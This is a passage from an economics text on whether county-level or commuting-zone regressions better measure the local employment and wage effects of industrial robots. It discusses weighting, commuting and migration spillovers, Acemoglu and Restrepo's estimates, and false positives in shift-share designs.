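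Population weights matter for a similar reason. The formula holds only if each zone's weight is the sum of its counties' weights. In an unweighted county regression, a zone with ten counties counts ten times as much as a zone with one, but in an unweighted zone regression they count equally. If the effect were the same everywhere, the weights would change only the precision of the estimate, but if the effect varies, they also change what the estimate measures. Since most counties lie outside metropolitan areas, an unweighted county regression mostly reflects rural areas. Weighting by population brings the estimate closer to the effect on the average person. Acemoglu and Restrepo report both weighted and unweighted estimates for robots.

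Inconsistent weights can also distort the estimate when the effect is the same everywhere. Shift-share exposure is usually an average over jobs, while the employment-to-population ratio is an average over residents. Imagine a zone with two counties:

| County | Jobs | Residents | Exposure | Change in employment ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory county | 30,000 | 20,000 | 4 | −2 |
| Residential county | 10,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

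In both counties the effect is −0.5 per unit of exposure. The employment ratio of the whole zone falls by 0.5 points, because only a quarter of its residents live in the factory county. Averaged over residents, the zone's exposure is 1, which gives the right effect. Averaged over jobs, its exposure is 3, and the effect looks like −0.17. (In reality, many of the factory's workers would live in the residential county, so the employment losses would be less concentrated.)

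Some confounders operate at only one scale. If the regions with the most robots were also declining for other reasons, the between-zone slope is too negative. Suppose the true effect is −0.3, the regional decline makes the between-zone slope −0.5, and the between-zone share is again 0.8. The county slope is then −0.46, only slightly closer to the true effect. A county regression with a separate intercept for each zone would find the true −0.3, because it compares only counties that experienced the same regional decline.

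Other confounders affect only comparisons inside zones. Factories are often in outlying counties where land is cheap, and these counties may be gaining jobs because people are moving to the suburbs. This would make the within-zone slope too close to zero, or even positive, and leave the zone slope unchanged. If the true effect is −0.5 and suburban growth pushes the within-zone slope to 0, the county slope is −0.4. Commuting, noisy data and suburban growth can all produce the same county estimate. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence from outside the regression, such as data on where laid-off workers live.

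Finally, for some outcomes, the change in a zone is not an exact average of the changes in its counties. A zone's employment-to-population ratio is the population-weighted average of its counties' ratios, and the weights change when people move. If residents move from a county with a low ratio to one with a high ratio, the zone's ratio can rise even if neither county's ratio changes.

Log wages are a bigger problem, because the log of an average isn't the average of the logs. Suppose two counties in a zone have equal numbers of workers, who earn $20 an hour in one and $40 in the other. If pay falls by 10 percent in the low-wage county, the zone's average wage drops from $30 to $29, or about 3 percent. If it falls by 10 percent in the high-wage county instead, the average drops to $28, or about 7 percent. The average of the two counties' log changes is a little over 5 percent in both cases.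 The log of a zone's average wage therefore gives more weight to changes in high-wage counties. Researchers with data on individual workers can avoid this by taking the log of each worker's wage before averaging across workers in the county or zone.

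## Commuting, migration and effects that cross boundaries

In the four-county example, commuting could explain why a county with no exposure lost as many jobs as its neighbor. Job losses also spread in other ways. Suppose a plant in county A installs robots and lays off 100 people, 40 of whom live in county B. Those 40 spend less at shops near their homes, so some shop workers in B lose hours. The laid-off workers also apply for jobs in B, which makes it harder for other jobseekers there to find work. Some families leave the region. The manufacturer may later move to cheaper land in B and take more jobs with it.

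### Workplace data and residence data

Employers' records, such as the Census Bureau's County Business Patterns, count jobs by workplace, while household surveys, such as the American Community Survey, count them by residence. The same 100 layoffs therefore look different in the two kinds of data:

| Change in employment | County A | County B | Whole zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace data | −100 | 0 | −100 |
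| Residence data | −60 | −40 | −100 |

Both rows are correct. The first is more useful to a county official worried about empty factory buildings, and the second to one who expects more people to need help with rent. But a researcher who relied on workplace data would conclude that the layoffs had no effect on county B.

The zone total is the same in both rows only if nobody commutes into the zone from outside. Monte, Redding and Rossi-Hansberg (2018), in *Commuting, Migration and Local Employment Elasticities*, used commuting data for 2006–2010 to measure how often people cross each kind of border:

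| | Median county | County at the 95th percentile | Median zone | Zone at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed residents who work outside the area | 27% | 59% | 7% | 22% |
| Workers who live outside the area | 20% | 43% | 7% | 15% |

Residence data would therefore miss about 7 of the 100 lost jobs in a typical zone and 20 in a typical county. Commuting across county borders has also become more common. In 1960, 91 percent of the workers who lived in the median county also worked there, but by 2000, 69 percent did.

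The number of jobs per employed resident ranges from 0.60 at the 5th percentile of counties to 1.18 at the 95th. For commuting zones, the range is only 0.87 to 1.04. A county study that divides workplace jobs by resident population can therefore produce a ratio that has little to do with how many residents work. This problem is much smaller for zones. Acemoglu and Restrepo got broadly similar results when they estimated the effect of robots on zones with household data and with job counts from County Business Patterns, but a county study could not assume that the two sources would agree.

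### County estimates can be too small or too large

Suppose counties A and B each have 10,000 residents, and A has an exposure of 1 and B has an exposure of 0. Their zone has an average exposure of 0.5. Another zone has no exposure, and nothing changes there.

In the residence data, the layoffs lower the employment-to-population ratio by 0.6 points in A and 0.4 points in B. Comparing the two counties gives an effect of −0.2 points per unit of exposure. The zone's ratio fell by 0.5 points with an exposure of 0.5, so comparing it with the unexposed zone gives an effect of −1.0 points per unit. The county comparison understates the effect by four-fifths because residents of B, the comparison county, also lost jobs.

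Suppose instead that the manufacturer closes the 100-job plant in A and opens an automated one in B with 60 workers. In the workplace data, A loses 1.0 point and B gains 0.6.

| | Change in A | Change in B | Effect from comparing counties | Effect from comparing zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors share the loss (residence data) | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Jobs move next door (workplace data) | −1.0 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

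Here the county comparison gives an estimate four times the actual effect because it counts the 60 relocated jobs twice, as a loss in A and as a gain in B. A regression on counties from many zones would give an estimate somewhere between those in the last two columns.

Local spending usually adds to the first kind of bias. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots also reduced employment in construction, retail and personal services, which mostly serve local customers. Some of those businesses are in the counties where factory workers live rather than where they work. Hiring can add to the second. After the layoffs, employers in B can recruit experienced workers who used to commute to A, so the number of jobs in B may rise even if no company moves.

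### Evidence from American counties

Bartik's 2021 study tests whether residents depend more on demand for labor in their own county or in the whole zone. The outcome is the yearly change in the employment rate of an area's residents between 2005 and 2016. The shock is a shift-share prediction of job growth, based on 1,079 industries. The coefficients give the percentage change in the employment rate when predicted jobs change by 1 percent:

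| Regression | County's own shock | Zone's shock |
|---|---|---|
| 669 counties, county shock only | 0.36 | |
| 240 zones, zone shock only | | 0.66 |
| 609 counties, both shocks | 0.12 | 0.51 |

In the last regression, the estimated effect of the county's own shock is not statistically significant, and that of the zone's shock is more than four times as large. County data alone would have given an estimate of 0.36, a little over half of the zone estimate, which is a large bias of the first kind.

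The results also fit the formula for between-zone and within-zone slopes. When a regression includes both shocks, the coefficient on the county's own shock is the within-zone slope (0.12), and the sum of the two coefficients is roughly the between-zone slope (0.63). The county-only estimate of 0.36 is about halfway between them, which suggests that around half of the variation in county shocks is among counties in the same zone. This share is approximate because the samples differ slightly.

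If a plant cuts 100 jobs in a county with about a third of its zone's jobs, the sample average, the estimates imply that employment rates across the zone fall by the equivalent of 63 jobs, 29 among residents of the plant's county and 34 among residents of the other counties. This assumes the estimates hold for losses as well as gains. Changes in migration account for most of the remaining 37 jobs. If the plant were elsewhere in the zone, the first county's residents would lose 17 jobs instead of 29. Living in the plant's county may therefore still matter, but the difference depends entirely on the insignificant coefficient of 0.12 and could be due to chance.

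Bartik also finds that jobs in a county grow when demand rises elsewhere in the zone, as suppliers and shops expand across county lines. To account for this, Bartik estimated the effect of the actual job growth that followed the shocks in each place. The zone's job growth then had about twice the effect of the county's own (0.37 against 0.18), although these estimates are imprecise. Commuting probably explains much of the zone's remaining effect. The pattern was similar in zones with more than a million residents, where one might expect distance within the zone to matter more. But the samples leave out counties with fewer than 65,000 residents and zones with fewer than 200,000, so they provide little evidence about the small factory towns that matter for research on robots.

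Monte and colleagues provide evidence for the opposite bias. They built a model of the US economy with trade, commuting and migration between 3,111 counties, and raised productivity by 5 percent in one county at a time. Each 1 percent of extra productivity increased the number of jobs in the county by about 0.5 to 2.5 percent, with an average of 1.5 percent. The number of employed residents rose by only 0.2 to 1.2 percent, and commuters made up the difference.

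The share of residents who work in their own county explains 89 percent of the differences in these job responses. County size, wages, land area and the size and wages of neighboring counties together explain only about half. An average county estimate is therefore a poor guide to the response in any particular county. Using larger areas doesn't fully solve this problem, since Monte and colleagues found similar variation across commuting zones.

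These results come from simulations, but the same study also has evidence from real plants. A corporate real estate magazine used to report the winning county and the runners-up in competitions for large new plants. In 82 such contests, employment in the winning county rose by 5.7 percent relative to the runners-up. The increase was larger where more people commute across the county line. The estimates imply a gain of about 3 percent in a county where 90 percent of residents work locally, and about 11 percent where only 60 percent do.

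Monte and colleagues conclude that the winners gained partly at their neighbors' expense, as workers switched to jobs across the county line. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the regression compares the winners with the runners-up, not with their neighbors. If the conclusion is right, adding up the winning counties' gains would overstate the number of jobs the plants created. The popular research design of comparing each county with the one next door can also exaggerate effects. In the simulations, the nearest county typically lost employment when its neighbor became more productive, which widened the gap between them.

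These findings are compatible with Bartik's because they concern different outcomes. Bartik measured whether residents have jobs, wherever those jobs are, and found that the effects spread across the zone. Monte and colleagues counted jobs by workplace, and neighboring counties compete for those jobs. So the direction of the bias in a county estimate depends partly on whether the employment data come from households or employers.

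### How far a shock travels

Analyses that use commuting zones treat every job in a zone as equally available to everyone who lives there. In *How Local Are Labor Markets?*, Manning and Petrongolo (2017) tested how people search for work, using data on unemployment and job vacancies from 2004 to 2006 in 8,850 wards of England and Wales, which are small districts with about 5,900 residents each. In their model, jobseekers choose where to apply by weighing the wage, the commute and the number of competing applicants. They fit the model to how quickly employers in each ward fill their vacancies.

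Manning and Petrongolo found that jobseekers strongly prefer nearby jobs. Given a random local job and a random job 5 km away at the same wage, a jobseeker would prefer the distant one only 19 percent of the time. Their model also closely reproduced actual commuting patterns, even though they did not use commuting data to estimate it. By this measure, the usual zones are much too large to describe one person's job market, since someone in the northern suburbs of a big city may never consider a job in the southern ones.

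The effects of a local shock can, however, spread beyond a few kilometers. Manning and Petrongolo simulated a doubling of vacancies in Stratford, a poor part of East London, from 464 to 928 in a month. Employers filled almost all the extra vacancies, but the number of Stratford's own unemployed who found work rose by only 0.6 percent. People in nearby wards applied for jobs in Stratford and sent fewer applications closer to home. The reduced competition in their own wards attracted applicants from slightly further out, and so on. About 60 percent of the additional exits from unemployment were more than 10 km from Stratford.

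Real events in Stratford were consistent with this. Before the 2012 Olympics, employers there advertised about ten times as many new vacancies as usual, but there was little or no visible increase in the number of local people leaving unemployment.

When Manning and Petrongolo repeated the simulation for every ward, 90 percent of the effect fell within about 31 km on average. Half of it fell within 14 km, while the median commute is 6 km. A study that compares the area around a shock with the area next to it, and assumes the second area is unaffected, will therefore tend to underestimate the effect. But the model holds the locations of vacancies and unemployed people fixed, so it can't show what happens when companies or families move.

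Bartik compares these distances with American geography. A circle that contains 90 percent of the effect covers just under 1,200 square miles, while the median US county covers 616. Most counties are too small to contain that much of the effect if Americans search over similar distances, and they may well search over longer ones. A zone of four counties is often large enough if the shock is near its center, but a shock at a plant close to the border will still affect the next zone.

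### What migration does to the employment ratio

The percentage change in an area's employment-to-population ratio is approximately the percentage change in employment minus the percentage change in population. When people leave an area after losing their jobs, its ratio therefore recovers somewhat, even though no jobs have come back.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced a commuting zone's total employment by about 2 percent. Population fell by 0.5 percent and the employment-to-population ratio by 1.5 percent, so migration accounted for about a quarter of the employment response. But the population estimates were imprecise and varied across specifications, so the true share could be quite different.

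A zone with 100,000 residents, 60,000 of whom have jobs, has an employment-to-population ratio of 60 percent. If employment falls by 2 percent and nobody moves, the ratio drops to 58.8 percent. If employment falls by the same amount but 500 residents leave, the ratio drops only to 59.1 percent, a decline of 0.9 percentage points instead of 1.2.

The people who leave also affect the areas used for comparison. Suppose all 500 move to an unexposed zone of the same size. If none of them finds work there, that zone's ratio falls to 59.7 percent, and the gap between the two zones shrinks to 0.6 points, half of what it would have been without migration. If all of them find work without displacing anyone, the gap is 1.1 points. In practice, people scatter across many zones, so the effect on any one of them is small. Neighboring counties are more likely to be affected, because people often move a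 short distance. Moves between counties in the same zone change the counties' ratios but not the zone's.

Later research found more migration, at least in some groups. In *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, Faber, Sarto and Tabellini compared the effects of robots and Chinese imports. Both sharply reduced manufacturing employment in exposed areas, but only robots led to a sizable fall in population. Their explanation is that robots also reduced employment outside manufacturing, while imports did not. A laid-off factory worker has less reason to stay if local shops and builders are cutting jobs too.

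In *Automation and Local Labour Markets*, Chopra and Mukherji (2025) estimated the effects of robots on the immigrant and US-born populations separately, using changes in working-age population across the 722 commuting zones from 1990 to 2015. Among people with no education beyond high school, one more robot per thousand workers reduced population growth by 5.5 percentage points per decade for immigrants and 1.0 points for people born in the United States. The immigrant estimate has a wide margin of error, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

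For these low-skilled immigrants, the drop in arrivals from other parts of the country contributed about as much to the response as the rise in departures. For low-skilled natives, the clearest change was in the number of people entering and leaving the 16-to-64 age group. Chopra and Mukherji suggest that some young natives may have gone to college and so left the low-skilled group. A falling population count therefore doesn't always mean that people moved away.

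The findings help explain why earlier estimates for the whole population were unclear. Chopra and Mukherji found no significant effect on the total number of immigrants, because highly educated immigrants did not respond in the same way and an average over everyone can hide a strong response in one group.

Migration by one group can also change the effect on another. In zones with the median share of low-skilled immigrants, robots reduced the wages of low-skilled natives by 0.07 percentage points less than in zones at the 25th percentile. On average, a higher immigrant share did not soften the effect on native employment. Two zones with the same exposure can have different wage losses partly because more workers left one of them. A regression that follows places captures the zone's milder wage loss but not how the people who left fared elsewhere.

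Migration can change which geographic unit seems to matter most. When Bartik used actual job growth instead of the shift-share prediction, the county's own growth appeared more important than the zone's (0.20 against 0.14), the reverse of the main result. Bartik's explanation is that people who move into a zone add jobs but tend to lower its employment rate, while people who move between counties within a zone often have high employment rates and raise the rate of the county they choose. The two kinds of moves bias the estimates in opposite directions. Predicted growth avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on who moved where.

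### Office jobs and remote work

These studies describe labor markets before remote work became common. Monte and colleagues' commuting data end in 2010, and Bartik's employment rate data end in 2016. Manning and Petrongolo's vacancy data cover 2004 to 2006 and come from government job centers, which mainly handle low-skilled work. Their distances may still be about right for warehouse jobs but are probably too short for an insurance analyst who goes to the office once a week.

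The British estimates give a rough idea of how much farther workers might look for jobs if they commuted less often. In Manning and Petrongolo's model, a jobseeker choosing between two jobs with the same wage is equally likely to prefer either if they are the same distance away. The chance of preferring the more distant job falls by a constant proportion with each extra kilometer, and is 19 percent when that job is 4 km farther away. If the worker commutes one day a week instead of five, and the burden of commuting falls in proportion, the chance rises to about 41 percent. The job would have to be about 20 km farther away for the chance to drop back to 19 percent. Commuting would still limit which of these jobs workers would take, but they would consider jobs over a much larger area, and many more of those jobs would be across a zone border.

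Fully remote jobs have no such limit. Suppose an insurer lays off 100 claims staff, 40 of whom worked from home in other states. If the company reports everyone at its head office, workplace data show a loss of 100 in the head office's zone, while residence data show a loss of 60 there. Merging neighboring counties made the two figures agree for the plant, but it doesn't for the insurer.

The lost income still has local effects, though, because the 40 remote workers buy groceries and pay for haircuts near home, and their neighbors lose some business when the paychecks stop. For office occupations, it therefore makes sense to measure exposure by where workers live as well as by where employers are, and to check whether the estimates agree. But people across the country compete for the same remote jobs. If AI reduces the number of remote jobs, people in lightly exposed areas will also find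 it harder to get one, and a comparison of places will miss that part of the loss.

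## Robot exposure in US commuting zones and how far the estimates were tested

An industrial robot is in a particular factory, unlike a remote claims job, but Acemoglu and Restrepo had no counts of robots by commuting zone. They used a shift-share measure to predict where robots went across 722 zones, then compared the predictions with changes in employment and wages from 1990 to 2007, just before the Great Recession. Many later studies follow this design.

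### Robot adoption in Europe as a guide to American factories

The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that surveys robot suppliers every year. It counts machines that run automatically, can be reprogrammed and can do several tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging. A textile loom doesn't qualify, because it has only one purpose. The federation breaks its counts down into 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. This breakdown starts in 1993 for several European countries but only in 2004 for the United States.

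The European data also help separate the effect of robots from the effects of whatever led American firms to buy them. An American carmaker might buy robots because its union has won higher wages, and the higher wages could reduce employment on their own. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured how quickly each industry adopted robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, partly because their populations were aging faster and they were short of middle-aged production workers. If an industry added many robots there, the likely reason is that the machines had become better at its work. The main measure excludes Germany, which was so far ahead that its adoption may be a poor guide to American industry.

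Using European data doesn't remove shocks that hit the same industry on both continents, such as competition from China. But within manufacturing, the industries that adopted more robots tended to have less growth in Chinese imports, with a correlation of −0.39. The heaviest adopters (cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products) also increased their value added by 2 to 4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, so they were probably not in general decline.

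### The adjusted penetration of robots

An industry can add robots because it automates more of its tasks, or because it expands and buys more of the machines it already uses. Only new automation displaces workers, so Acemoglu and Restrepo subtract the robots that growth alone would have added:

APR_i = (M_i,2007 − M_i,1993) / L_i − q_i × M_i,1993 / L_i

APR_i is the "adjusted penetration of robots" in industry i, averaged across the five countries. M is the number of robots, L is the industry's employment in 1990 (in thousands), and q is the growth of its output from 1993 to 2007. Suppose an industry went from 4 to 12 robots per thousand 1990 workers while its output grew by 50 percent. Output growth alone would have added 2 robots per thousand workers, so the industry's adjusted penetration is 6 rather than 8.

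The formula comes from their model. Let θ be the share of an industry's tasks that robots do, Y its output, and γ_M and γ_L the productivity of a robot and of a worker. The industry then uses M = θY/γ_M robots and L = (1 − θ)Y/γ_L workers. If θ and Y both rise slightly, the number of robots rises by Y × dθ/γ_M because of new automation and by M × dY/Y because of growth. Subtracting the growth part and dividing by L gives

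dM/L − (dY/Y) × (M/L) = [dθ/(1 − θ)] × (γ_L/γ_M)

On the right-hand side, dθ/(1 − θ) is the displacement effect, as a fraction of the industry's workers. The ratio γ_L/γ_M converts displaced workers into the number of robots that do the same work. If one robot does the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume elsewhere in the article, an industry that automates 5 percent of its labor has an adjusted penetration of about 17 robots per thousand workers.

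The adjustment makes little difference, since most industries had few robots in 1993. The plain increase in robots per worker accounts for 96 percent of the variation across industries. Electronics is the exception, because it already had many robots and then grew quickly.

Each zone's exposure combines these figures with its industry shares from 1970. Exposure is 0.27 to 0.67 robots per thousand workers in many zones, but between 5 and 10 in parts of the Rust Belt and Texas. Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, has about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, at the 25th. Detroit, near the top, has about nine more than West Palm Beach, near the bottom.

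These are predictions, so Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether robots went to the exposed zones, using data on robot integrators, the companies that install, program and maintain robots. More exposed zones had more integrators.

### The main estimates

The employment outcome is the share of residents who work as private-sector employees, which leaves out government workers and the self-employed. The wage estimates track 250 groups of workers in each zone, defined by sex, age, education and race, because average pay could otherwise appear to rise simply because the lowest-paid workers had lost their jobs. The robot data start in 1993, so the change from 1990 to 2000 is scaled down to match the seven years from 1993 to 2000.

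The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Regression | Employment-to-population ratio (points) | Hourly wages (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| European-based exposure, controls for region only | −0.44 (0.09) | −1.22 (0.16) |
| European-based exposure, all controls | −0.45 (0.06) | −0.88 (0.13) |
| US exposure, instrumented | −0.39 (0.09) | −0.77 (0.15) |

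The full set of controls covers the age, sex, education and race of each zone's residents, along with the zone's population, the size and type of its manufacturing sector, its exposure to Chinese imports and its share of routine jobs. Adding them barely changes the employment estimate but reduces the wage estimate by more than a quarter.

The first two rows are "reduced-form" estimates, which relate American outcomes directly to exposure based on European robots. The last row is an instrumented estimate, which gives the effect per American robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo first estimated that American exposure rises by 1.15 robots for each additional robot of European-based exposure. Dividing −0.45 by 1.15 gives −0.39. This estimate is less precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.57 to −0.21. It also relies on stretching the American industry data for 2004–2007 to cover 14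 years, although another way of filling in the missing years gives −0.40.

Reduced-form coefficients are hard to compare across studies because they depend on how each study measures exposure. In the 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a different summary of European adoption and got a reduced-form employment coefficient of −0.75. American exposure rose by 2.03 for each unit of that measure, so the instrumented estimate was −0.37. Between the two versions, the reduced-form coefficient shrank by 40 percent, while the estimated effect of an American robot hardly changed. Reduced-form coefficients from a county study and a zone study could likewise differ just because the studies measure exposure differently.

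An effect of −0.39 points means that each additional robot reduced a zone's employment by about six jobs, relative to other zones. This is more than the roughly three people whose work a robot does because it includes losses outside the factory. In the reduced-form estimate, manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 of the 0.45-point fall in employment. Most of the rest is in businesses that serve local customers, and a county study could attribute those losses to places with no robots. Men's losses are concentrated in manufacturing, while women's are larger outside it. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had left the labor force, so the unemployment rate alone would miss most of the effect.

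### Outliers, controls and earlier trends

Seven of the ten most exposed zones are in Michigan, two are in Ohio, and the last is Wilmington, Delaware. Car plants explain much of this pattern. The negative employment effect doesn't depend on these ten zones, since the reduced-form estimate is −0.57 without them and −0.45 with them. If anything, they lost fewer jobs per robot than the other zones did. But dropping them more than doubles the standard error, to 0.14, because they account for much of the variation in exposure, so the two estimates are compatible. The wage estimate moves slightly toward zero without them, from −0.88 to −0.78.

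Acemoglu and Restrepo also report that their results hold when they exclude Detroit alone, use statistical methods that give outliers less influence, or add a separate intercept for each state. The estimates remain negative and significant when they use industry shares from 1990 instead of 1970, or adoption rates from other sets of European countries.

Leaving out the control for the share of employment in textiles, paper and printing matters more, making the employment estimates about 30 percent smaller. These industries bought few robots but shrank quickly for other reasons, including imports and the rise of digital media. Places that relied on them therefore lost many jobs despite little exposure to robots, which makes the exposed zones look better by comparison when the control is left out. Including it seems right.

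The choice of years makes an even larger difference. These are the instrumented estimates with all controls:

| Period | Employment-to-population ratio (points) | Hourly wages (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 (0.09) | −0.77 (0.15) |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 (0.08) | −1.13 (0.17) |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 (0.07) | −1.19 (0.18) |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 (0.07) | −1.60 (0.19) |

In both cases, extending the period to 2014 makes the employment loss smaller and the wage loss larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept adjusting in the affected zones, which may have reversed some of the initial fall in employment. This explanation fits their model, but the longer periods also include the Great Recession and the rescue of the American car industry, which could have affected the same zones.

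If exposed zones were already declining before the robots arrived, the estimated effect of robots would reflect that older decline. To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo regressed employment changes from 1970 to 1990 on later exposure to robots. The population-weighted coefficient is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.07, so an earlier decline as steep as the later one is very unlikely.

The evidence against an earlier decline is weaker when every zone counts equally. The coefficient is then −0.22, with a standard error of 0.15. It isn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to −0.51, about as large as the unweighted estimate for the robot years, so small exposed zones may already have been losing ground. But the unweighted estimate for the robot years is still −0.55 after controlling for each zone's own employment change from 1970 to 1990, so a simple continuation of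 the old trend is not a good explanation.

### The gap between weighted and unweighted estimates

In another test, they split the data into two periods, 1990–2000 and 2000–2007. With two observations per zone, they could give each zone its own intercept, which removes any trend that continued at the same pace through both periods. The estimate then depends on whether a zone such as Detroit did worse in the period when its exposure grew faster, rather than on how Detroit compares with Omaha.

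The employment estimates, again in reduced form and with all controls, are:

| Regression | Weighted by population | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| One change, 1990–2007 | −0.45 (0.06) | −0.52 (0.12) |
| Two periods | −0.55 (0.05) | −0.74 (0.09) |
| Two periods, with zone trends | −0.51 (0.08) | −1.01 (0.12) |

When the regressions include zone trends, the unweighted estimate is twice the weighted one, and the gap is more than four times the larger standard error. The wage estimates also differ, at −1.61 percent with weights and −2.65 percent without. Small zones have much more influence in the unweighted regressions.

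The gap is large only when the estimate depends on the timing of exposure within each zone. In the first row it is only 0.07, well within the margin of error. Robots could plausibly do more damage in small labor markets, because a welder who loses a job in a zone with one big plant has few other employers to turn to. But if that explained the gap, it should probably be large in the first row too.

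Robot adoption in the car industry sped up after 2000, so in zones with car plants the regression with zone trends largely compares the years after 2000 with the 1990s. The trends remove a steady decline but not a sudden one, so if parts suppliers in small towns lost contracts after 2000 for reasons unrelated to robots, the estimated effect of robots would include those losses.

A few large zones may also explain part of the gap. In the two-period regression without zone trends, dropping the ten most exposed zones moves the weighted estimate from −0.55 to −0.70, most of the way to the unweighted −0.74. The weighted estimate may therefore be smaller because of what happened in Detroit, rather than because robots do less harm in big labor markets generally. Errors in measuring exposure are a less likely explanation, because they are probably largest in small zones and would pull the unweighted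 estimate toward zero.

Whether weighting makes the estimated effect larger or smaller depends on the data source. In the 2017 working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo used household data to estimate an effect on private employment of −0.75 with weights and −1.12 without. With employers' job counts, the estimates were −1.31 with weights and −1.12 without.

None of these comparisons can show what would happen with counties, because a county and a commuting zone can be small for different reasons. A rural zone with 20,000 residents is small because few people commute into it from farther away, so laid-off workers there mostly have to find work in the zone or move. A suburban county may be small because its border cuts through a large labor market, in which case laid-off workers can drive to jobs in the next county.

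Zone regressions, weighted or unweighted, also discard the differences among counties in the same zone. Suppose a quarter of the variation in exposure across counties is within zones, and the zone slope is −0.51. The county slope would then be −0.38 if the within-zone slope is 0, and −0.63 if it is −1. The published estimates are compatible with either within-zone slope.

The gap between the weighted and unweighted zone estimates matters when comparing county and zone studies. If an unweighted county regression gave an estimate of −1, the effect would be about twice as large as the weighted zone estimate of −0.51. But it would match the unweighted zone estimate, so the difference could come entirely from the weights.

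### The reasons for using commuting zones

Acemoglu and Restrepo use commuting zones as a proxy for local labor markets. They acknowledge that trade, migration and the invention of new tasks for workers have effects beyond a zone's borders, but they cite earlier research in which much of the adjustment to economic shocks took place locally in the short and medium run. This is a good argument for comparing places, but it doesn't favor zones over counties or metropolitan areas. Autor, Dorn and Hanson's work on Chinese imports, one of the studies they cite, also used commuting zones, so it can't show that zones are better than the alternatives.

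Their model provides a stronger reason, because it assumes that each area has a single wage and a single pool of workers, and that local services employ and serve only residents. A commuting zone fits these assumptions much better than a county does, because far fewer residents commute across its border. Metropolitan areas also fit fairly well, but they leave out some of the most exposed places. Alpena, Houghton Lake and Sault Ste. Marie, all among the ten most exposed zones, are small towns in northern Michigan outside any metropolitan area.

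None of the checks the article describes, including those in its online tables, uses counties, metropolitan areas or a redrawn map of the zones. Excluding Detroit, testing for earlier trends and adding controls help to show whether robots caused the losses, but they do not measure differences among counties in the same zone.

Two of the checks have some bearing on the choice of unit. First, the household data agree with employers' job counts, which suggests that commuting across zone borders doesn't distort the employment estimate much. Second, adding a separate intercept for each state leaves only comparisons among zones in the same state. The formula for between-zone and within-zone slopes also applies to zones within states. If the within-state slope is close to the overall estimate, the between-state slope must be too, so merging zones into states would change the estimate little. This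 holds only for states in the same census division, since the main regressions already include an intercept for each of the nine divisions. It is also evidence only about areas larger than commuting zones.

A county version would need different data for some outcomes, including employment ratios and wages, which come from public census files that group small counties together to protect respondents' privacy. But the job counts and some of the income and migration data start out as county figures, which Acemoglu and Restrepo add up to zones. A researcher could use the job counts to run the employment regression on counties and estimate the within-zone slope directly.

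Foote and colleagues' replication code and data (2020) would make it even easier to test other zone borders, although they posted this version six months after the robot article appeared. A fair test would use the same years, controls, exposure measure and weights for every set of borders, because changing the years alone moved the instrumented employment estimate from −0.25 to −0.59.

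## Why more areas do not mean more precise estimates

A county version of the robot regression would have about 3,100 observations instead of 722. The larger number would roughly halve the standard error if every area were an independent experiment, but the counties contain the same workers and plants as the zones, and their exposure comes from the same 19 industry figures for robot growth.

Suppose car sales fall for a reason unrelated to robots, in the same years that car plants install many robots. Detroit, Lansing and Wilmington, Delaware, all lose jobs because of the fall in sales. If a regression treats them as three independent pieces of evidence about robots, its standard errors will be too small. Splitting the Detroit zone into its counties only adds more observations of the same fall in sales.

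Smaller areas can still make an estimate somewhat more precise, because exposure varies more among counties than among zones. This gain depends on the other influences on employment also differing from county to county, which commuting makes less likely.

### Random shocks that look significant

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, measured how often the usual methods go wrong. They took the actual changes in employment rates from 2000 to 2007 in 722 commuting zones and the 1990 employment shares of 396 manufacturing industries. Then, 30,000 times, they gave each industry a random number in place of a real shock, computed each zone's exposure and ran the regression. The random numbers can't have affected employment, so a test at the 5 percent level should find a significant effect about 5 percent of the time.

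With standard errors that treat zones as independent, the test found one 48.5 percent of the time. Many researchers, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, instead cluster standard errors by state, which allows for any correlation among zones in the same state. That reduced the false positives only to 38.1 percent. Adão and colleagues also repeated the exercise with counties, with fewer industries and with occupations:

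| Areas and shocks | Actual spread of the estimates (standard deviation) | Typical standard error, clustered by state | False positives, areas treated as independent | False positives, clustered by state | False positives, industry-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones, 396 industries | 2.00 | 0.92 | 48.5% | 38.1% | 7.8% |
| Counties, 396 industries | 0.65 | 0.30 | 47.3% | 36.3% | 8.0% |
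| Zones, 20 industries | 3.19 | 0.96 | 70.6% | 56.1% | 12.0% |
| Zones, 331 occupations | 8.59 | 2.45 | 83.5% | 62.4% | 24.9% |

(In the last row, the last column refers to the same method applied to occupations.)

Switching from zones to counties hardly changes the false positive rate. With either unit, the state-clustered standard error is only 46 percent of the actual spread of the estimates. The county estimates vary less than the zone estimates, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the unit on precision, because the county estimates use employers' records and the zone estimates use household surveys.

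The number of industries affects precision more than the number of areas does. Estimates vary much more with 20 industries, about as many as in the robot data, than with 396, but the state-clustered standard error is nearly the same. A researcher who looked only at the standard error would not notice the loss of precision. More detailed robot data could therefore improve precision more than smaller areas would, provided the narrower industries adopted robots for separate reasons.

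The high error rates for occupations matter for research on AI, which often builds exposure from occupation scores. The rates may be high because areas differ mainly in a few ways, such as how much office work they have, so 331 occupations provide far fewer separate comparisons. Adão and colleagues have a more cautious version of their method that keeps false positives at 4.0 percent even for occupations, but its typical confidence interval is 11 times as wide as the state-clustered one, so only a very large estimate would be statistically significant.

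### Standard errors based on industries

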